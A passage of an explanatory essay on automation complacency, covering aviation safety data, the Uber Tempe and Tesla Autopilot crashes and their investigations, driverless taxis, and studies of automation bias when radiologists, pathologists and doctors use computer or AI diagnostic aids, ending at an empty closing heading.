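Flying became far safer during the decades when automation spread. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Hart also said that "automation has made aviation safer" in the remarks in which he criticised the Asiana crew (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014).

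He is very probably right, but the fall does not show how much safer automation made flying. Over the same period, engines became more reliable, and weather radar, air traffic control, crew training and accident investigation improved. Some of the most successful devices, such as ground proximity warnings, alert pilots and leave the flying to them, so their success is not evidence for handing control to a computer. Airbus's accident statistics offer a closer comparison, showing fewer loss-of-control crashes per flight in aircraft with computer-enforced limits than in the previous generation. But Airbus has an interest in the result, and the newer aircraft differ in other ways.

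The accident record is also weak evidence that pilots have become worse. Loss of control now accounts for a larger share of deaths, but that can happen when other kinds of accident become less common. If crashes into terrain fell from 60 to 10 and losses of control fell from 40 to 20, loss of control would rise from 40% of the total to 67% despite halving in number.

The figures make it hard to argue for going back to cockpits with little automation, because the whole set of changes has saved more lives than any loss of pilot skill has taken. They do not show that pilots fly by hand often enough, or that an autothrottle needs a state in which it neither holds the speed nor automatically resumes control of it. An airline could keep the automation while changing how often pilots fly by hand and how the autothrottle works.

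## Uber's test car in Tempe and Tesla's Autopilot: drivers as monitors

After the autopilot disconnected, the pilots of Air France 447 had more than four minutes before the crash. A driver supervising an automated car may have two seconds to react, usually with no colleague in the next seat and little or no training.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. In a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road all the time and take over when needed. Uber was developing a Level 4 system, which would need no driver on the routes it was built for. While the software was unfinished, an employee sat behind the wheel to catch its mistakes, much as Tesla's customers had to do with Autopilot.

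### Tempe: the last six seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's recordings to reconstruct the crash to the tenth of a second.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path | Operator |
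|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Looks up about a second before impact |
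| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | | | Takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions every time the classification changed. With only one position left, it could not detect that she was moving sideways, so it relied on how objects of each type usually move. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

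When the software predicted a collision, it held off braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

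The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, the standard car also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

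### The operator's part and Uber's

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity. Her lawyers later said that she was looking at work messages on a company phone and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

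The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to the term is weaker here than in most accidents, because a camera had recorded how little she watched the road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same section of road, and nothing had happened. But Uber prohibited operators from using phones, and although complacency can explain why breaking this rule seemed safe, it does not excuse it.

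Uber had made her job harder about five months earlier, when it cut the crew from two people to one. One person had watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. A simpler tablet let one person do both, and Uber could put more cars on the road, but the operator now had to look away at times to record events. A colleague in the next seat would have made it awkward for her to watch television, but would not necessarily have spotted Herzberg. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students missed as many problems as people working alone.

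In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones. But supervisors rarely watched video from the cameras facing the operators, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. This ranking seems lenient towards Uber. Vasquez could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe on repetitive routes and relied on each of them to notice an emergency without an alert, so one of them was likely to miss something eventually.

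Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay, and none of these changes depended on finding more conscientious operators.

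### Two fatal Tesla crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) shows how little the system required of him. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings, six of which progressed to a chime, and he cleared each one by briefly touching the wheel. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to highways and roads with entry and exit ramps, but the software let him use it on a road with cross traffic.

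The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for not paying attention because he relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that Autopilot's design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods.

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and into the space between the motorway and an exit. The car accelerated to 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver, who already knew about the fault. Four days before the crash, he had texted a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the barrier again at that junction. The car's data show two similar swerves in the previous month, apparently at the same place, and both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds. On the day of the crash, a game was open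 on his phone, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

Like the Buncefield supervisors, he relied on equipment he knew was faulty. He would have learned little more from a warning in the manual. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the limitations that made Autopilot steer out of the lane, his distraction, probably by the game, and his over-reliance on the system. An intact cushion in front of the barrier would probably have saved him, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not replaced it.

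### What the sensors measure

Autopilot monitored both drivers with a torque sensor, which measures twisting force on the steering wheel and so registers a hand that pulls slightly against it. A camera-based monitor films the driver's face, usually under infrared light so it works at night, and software estimates where the head or eyes are pointing.

| | Steering-wheel torque | Camera |
|---|---|---|
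| What it detects | Force on the wheel | Direction of the head or eyes |
| What it misses | A driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone, or a weight hung on the wheel | A driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else |
| What can cause false warnings | A hand that rests too lightly on the wheel | Sunglasses, glare or an unusual sitting position |

A camera is the better choice because driving is mainly a visual task, but it can't measure whether the driver understands what is in view. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, and 21 of them crashed into it even though they were looking at it, some with their hands on the wheel. Many had expected the car to handle the situation, an expectation that neither kind of sensor could have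 detected.

The timing of warnings also matters. In the Mountain View crash, Autopilot allowed up to three minutes without detectable force on the wheel, and it gave no warning in the last 15 minutes of the trip. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds. Tesla told the NTSB that it designed its cars in Europe to meet this limit, so the longer interval in the United States was not technically necessary. A warning after 15 seconds is too late to prevent a crash that develops in three seconds, as many do, but short intervals can still discourage drivers from settling into another activity.

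### How Tesla and the regulator responded

In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to monitor drivers' attention more effectively and to prevent people from using driver-assistance systems in conditions they were not designed for. The other five replied with their plans, but Tesla gave no official response, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (Krisher, 2021) reported that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, was still asking Tesla to act four years later. Tesla did not have to comply, because the NTSB can only recommend changes.

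Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the company's rejection of eye tracking in a 2018 tweet, calling it "ineffective", according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla’s ‘Completely Inadequate’ Tech*. But Tesla shortened the intervals between warnings after both fatal crashes, and from 2016 it locked drivers out of automatic steering if they needed too many warnings. In 2021 it began using cameras inside the car to monitor drivers for inattention, according to BloombergQuint's *Tesla criticized for not responding to accident investigators*.

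Tesla also sells a more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which handles city streets but still requires supervision. Bishop (2023) reports in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* that Musk agreed with a Twitter user's suggestion to stop reminding drivers to hold the wheel once they had more than 10,000 miles of experience with the system, and said an update was coming. Research on complacency suggests that experienced users may need the reminders most.

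The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 reported crashes, 467 of which turned out to be relevant:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
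- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The last group resembles Flight 401, whose crew did not notice that altitude hold had disengaged. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. These counts can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they do not include the miles driven without a crash. They do support the agency's narrower conclusion that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving.

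In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million US cars with Autopilot and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it immediately opened another into whether the update worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and owners had to opt in to part of it and could easily opt out again.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving. In October 2024 it began investigating crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA opened another investigation in June 2026, after a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model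 3 slams into home* (2026) reported that the driver told deputies a driving assistance system was on, but the driver's statement does not prove that it was.

### A jury verdict and the names

In April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. He accepted responsibility but testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

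In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Unlike the Arizona criminal case, in which only the operator faced charges, the civil suit allowed the jury to hold the driver mostly responsible and still penalise Tesla for making his mistake more likely.

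The plaintiffs had also argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged over-trust. The NTSB wrote in its Tempe report that names such as Autopilot, ProPilot and Pilot Assist could add to public confusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a survey in 2019 in which 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought so for any of four other names. The respondents knew only the names, so the survey is good evidence that the name "Autopilot" raises expectations among people who have not used the system.

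Names probably matter less once people have used a system. In another IIHS survey, published in 2022, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a more modest name, but it lets people drive with their hands off the wheel, which may affect their view of the system more than its name does.

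In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the second name. It avoided a 30-day suspension of its sales licence by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in California. These changes may help new buyers, but they are unlikely to change the habits of people who have used the system for years.

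### Attention over weeks, and crashes over millions of miles

Most experiments on monitoring last an hour or two, but IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have followed drivers for longer. Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. Drivers whose car had Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, after a month as at the start. The groups were small. The drivers knew that cameras were filming them, so they probably behaved no better at other times.

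In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. Over the month, fewer reminders escalated to stronger warnings, because drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time. Many then went back to what they had been doing. Therac-25 operators had similarly learned to press P because the machine paused so often.

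Whether this makes driving more dangerous depends on how many hazards the automation handles. Because the driver backs up the system, a hazard causes a crash only if both mishandle it. Suppose an ordinary driver mishandles one hazard in 1,000, and a Level 2 system handles 99% of hazards. Crashes fall by half if the driver catches 95% of the rest, but double if an inattentive driver catches only 80%. Crashes increase whenever the driver catches fewer than 90%, even though the system handles nearly every hazard.

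Tesla's crash figures don't isolate Autopilot's effect on safety, because people use it mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, compared with one per 993,000 miles in its cars without Autopilot and a US average of one per 702,000. To illustrate the effect of road type, suppose cars crashed 0.5 times per million miles on motorways and 2 times on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles were on motorways, Autopilot's crash rate would be 58% lower even if it had no effect on safety. The national average also includes older cars and may count less serious crashes.

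Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, tested how much road type affected some of Tesla's earlier crash figures. Cars on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas with only basic safety features in use, but the gap shrank to 10% after he adjusted for motorway driving. Tesla does not publish enough data for outsiders to make all the necessary adjustments.

Insurance and police data are a better guide because they don't come from the companies that sell the systems. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation reported that, in Nissan and BMW cars, automatic emergency braking and similar aids were associated with fewer crashes, but found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation reduced crashes further. IIHS's president compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows or heated seats. Newer systems could still have a benefit, but emergency braking has a clear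 advantage in keeping drivers attentive, because they do the driving themselves until a crash is close.

### Taking the driver out

Google considered selling a motorway assistance system more than a decade ago and tried it on its employees. Cameras filmed them putting on make-up, using phones and in one case sleeping at motorway speed. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's sister company Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that this was why the company gave up on systems that relied on a driver to take over. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

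The crash data for Waymo's driverless cars are encouraging. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. Waymo's figures for 96 million miles, up to June 2025, showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The researchers worked for Waymo and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, but that uncertainty is unlikely to explain so large a difference. It is too early to be as confident about deaths, because the US rate is about 1.3 per 100 million miles, and human drivers would be expected to have only one or two in 96 million miles.

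Without a driver, nobody in the car can correct an error that the software does not detect. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over, because its software had misclassified the type of collision. An attentive driver would almost certainly have kept the car stopped. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas.

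Driverless services still have operators in a sense. Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, though the car continues to drive itself. These workers answer specific questions instead of watching for hours for something to go wrong, so they have less opportunity to become complacent, but they could give a wrong answer if the car sends them misleading information.

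Waymo's record does not show how safely other companies' cars drive. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car. NHTSA is reviewing a petition that claims Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones, and the agency puts the fleet concerned at about 1,000 cars, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. A company that removes the driver because people monitor poorly still has to show that its software can drive safely without one.

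## Computer aids in medical diagnosis, from mammography software to AI

A doctor reading a scan with software has years of training in the task and can usually take the time to look again, unlike a driver supervising an automated car. Doctors in experiments still follow wrong advice from the software, and sometimes miss cancers they had caught without it. But in a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI, radiologists found more cancers with AI.

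### Mammography software before AI

The first widely used aid was computer-aided detection, or CAD. It analysed a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and marked areas that might be cancer. The radiologist then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The FDA approved CAD in 1998, but in 2001 US radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

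Much of the early support for CAD came from tests on selected images. In one, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was discovered after a negative screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42% of these cancers, compared with 32% without it. They also recalled 24% of the other women, compared with 17% without it.

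Studies of ordinary screening found no clear benefit from CAD. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms in which clinics that adopted CAD recalled slightly more women but caught no larger share of cancers. Lehman and colleagues then compared 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and cleared about the same share of healthy women either way. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this second result because it came from a subgroup and the study was observational.

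They also calculated that, on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To act on that one correct mark, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones. Therac-25 operators had learned to clear their machine's messages with less pressure to do so.

By then CAD cost more than $400 million a year in the United States. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the study, Fenton argued that society should not invest broadly in a medical technology until large studies have shown that it works in practice. This would have been good advice in 2002, when the higher payment gave clinics a reason to buy CAD whether or not it helped patients.

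### The most skilled readers

Computer-aided detection (CAD) can help some readers and hinder others even when its average effect is near zero. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a British trial in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with CAD and once without. They scored each reader's skill without CAD as the share of cancers recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy women recalled. With CAD, the six most skilled readers' detection rate for the 15 hardest cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points, while the other 44 readers' rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 points.

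The loss is about 13 decisions out of 89, and its true size is very uncertain because the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. Some of the six readers may also have been lucky in the session without CAD. But a loss is plausible, because CAD correctly marked only 4 of the 15 hard cancers (27%), while these six readers caught 40% of them unaided. Relying on CAD could therefore have lowered their detection rate.

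### How an unmarked area becomes evidence of health

The same four researchers had already found a likely mechanism in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). They gave 20 readers 60 mammograms with CAD's marks, chosen so that CAD missed 20 of the 30 cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without the marks.

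| What CAD did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Left the whole mammogram unmarked | 21% | 46% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group without CAD did somewhat better even on the cancers that CAD had marked, so its readers may have been slightly more skilled. But the gap was nearly three times as large on the unmarked mammograms.

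Readers had reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring, even though CAD's makers intended marks only to show where to look and their absence to mean nothing. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer, and the software marks 90% of cancers but leaves 30% of healthy mammograms unmarked. About 2,990 mammograms will be unmarked, and five of them will be from women with cancer. The chance of cancer is therefore about 1 in 600 for a woman with an unmarked mammogram, compared with 1 in 200 for the whole group.

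Alberdi and colleagues suggest that this reassurance may lead readers to search a blank mammogram less carefully, which would be an ordinary omission error, or to treat the missing mark as a second opinion that something ambiguous is harmless. The second habit is harder to justify because the calculation applies to the average cancer, not to ambiguous ones. CAD failed to mark 11 of the 15 hardest cancers in the British trial, so the lack of a mark on a faint, doubtful area is very weak evidence that the area is harmless.

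The experiment probably exaggerated the harm. A third of the mammograms that the software left unmarked showed cancer, which would never happen in a clinic, and the readers had learned from the earlier trial to expect a more sensitive tool.

### Radiologists and pathologists with wrong AI advice

Modern AI learns to recognise cancer from large numbers of images and is far more accurate than the old software, so its advice is more worth following. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

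| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) cites the loss among skilled CAD users as evidence for the title's claim. These results support a weaker claim, because the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist a wrong suggestion, though they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. It is unclear how many of these errors the AI caused because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the radiologists never rated the mammograms without it.

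In *Automation bias in action*, a British experiment published in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

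The readers' eye movements changed much less. On these cancers, their gaze settled 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Such small changes are unlikely to explain a fall of 32 percentage points. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, unlike Skitka's students, who seem to have followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not look at the gauges.

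Surprisingly, readers did better with the AI on healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked, clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. The AI showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them. On one healthy mammogram with a highest score of 35%, the number of readers who marked something for recall fell from six to two. If low scores did reassure readers, the AI made them less inclined to recall anyone, which helped healthy women but harmed those whose cancer it had missed.

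Other recent experiments have produced less extreme results. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. They followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to the site's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real AI with its natural errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with the AI's estimate. The percentage matters because a common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or 7%, an expert followed the AI from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong one. In 29 judgements, an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one.

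The experts' average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. But an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold. If the true figure is 28%, an expert who changes an estimate from 40% to 24% cuts the error from 12 points to 4 but wrongly concludes that the sample is unsuitable for the test. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether the clinic needs an accurate estimate or a correct decision.

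The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk from a wrong estimate was higher. But some of these reversals might have happened without the AI, because experts also change their minds between two readings of the same image, and no group did the task twice without AI to show how often. Time pressure did not make the reversals more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

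### Faulty advice from language models

Advice from a language model such as ChatGPT may be harder for doctors to check than an AI's mark on an image, because it is an argument in fluent prose rather than something they can compare with the image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The researchers had inserted serious mistakes into one group's advice, while the other group's was free of errors. The doctors with the flawed advice scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

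Dratsch has recommended teaching doctors how an AI reaches its conclusions and making them feel accountable for their own, according to the Radiological Society of North America. All the doctors in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, and about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial shows that a substantial course does not make doctors immune to automation bias. It cannot show whether the course reduced the bias, because it had no untrained group. No group worked without ChatGPT either, so the 12-point gap is between doctors given good advice and doctors given bad advice. Doctors with no advice might have scored within that range or outside it.

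The same group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 trained doctors six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic-light rating and a score for each piece of advice, both produced by three language models from different families. These doctors scored significantly higher than the others.

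This is a promising way to direct attention to the cases that need it, but the test conditions favoured it. The researchers had planted the errors in one model's advice, so the other models were unlikely to share them. In practice, language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake independently. A green light would then make a wrong answer more convincing. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm failed in a similar way, staying silent because it compared two estimates with the same error.

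### The colonoscopy study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how experienced doctors performed without AI after working with it. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. An AI can highlight suspected adenomas on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such an AI at the end of 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

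Bainbridge's account of deskilling predicts such a fall, and six percentage points is enough to matter to patients. But the study compared different patients at different times, and other things had changed. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before. Lost skill should have mattered less when the AI was on, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

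Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, and searched less actively when it was off. A reminder or a few weeks without AI might reverse that habit, and the researchers did not test whether the change lasted. The study does not yet establish that AI deskills doctors, but it is a good reason to run a longer trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without AI and regularly tests both groups unaided.

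### Trials in which patients did better

The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled women in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms.

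Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in a group of almost the same size screened without it. False alarms affected 1.5% of women with AI and 1.4% without, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screenings and are often ones that the screening missed. Their final results, published in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is too small to prove that AI prevented any, but the results make a serious increase in missed cancers unlikely. Nobody yet knows whether screening with AI will reduce deaths.

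Results from elsewhere point the same way:

- In Germany, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women and found 17.6% more cancers per woman screened when radiologists used AI, with no rise in recalls. The radiologists chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.
- Hassan and colleagues (2023) combined 21 randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without.
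- In Nairobi, a language model checked clinicians' notes for mistakes in a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though their patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study.

### How both sets of results can be true

The experiments mostly test how readers perform when the AI is wrong, and they make it wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic. The trials measure the total effect of using an AI that is usually right. In the British eye-tracking experiment, readers caught 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers the AI missed. With the same drop and an AI that misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, readers would catch 32 fewer of those 100. To make up for that, they would have to catch 32 more of the other 900, an improvement of less than 4 points.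 In the experiment, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35%. At that rate, readers would need to improve by about 17 points on the rest.

The outcome therefore depends largely on the quality of the aid. CAD produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer it might find, so its benefit was small enough that a modest amount of misplaced reassurance could cancel it. Gommers, who led an eye-tracking study in the Netherlands that found radiologists more accurate with AI, told the RSNA that the risk from wrong suggestions is relatively low because current systems perform about as well as radiologists. That is reasonable on average, but errors could be much more common at a clinic whose scanners or patients differ from those in the AI's training data.

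In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI also directed the second radiologist's time to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, whereas CAD had added marks to the images one radiologist was reading. Some of the benefit may have come from this use of the second radiologist's time rather than from radiologists following the AI's advice.

Automation bias can harm some patients even when AI improves overall results. Some women in MASAI may have had a cancer that a radiologist dismissed because of a low AI score but would have caught alone. The trial could not identify these women, because nobody knows what the same radiologist would have decided without the AI. It also did not test how well its radiologists would read if the AI were switched off, so even a clear benefit from AI would not rule out a decline in their own skills.

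### What clinics do about it

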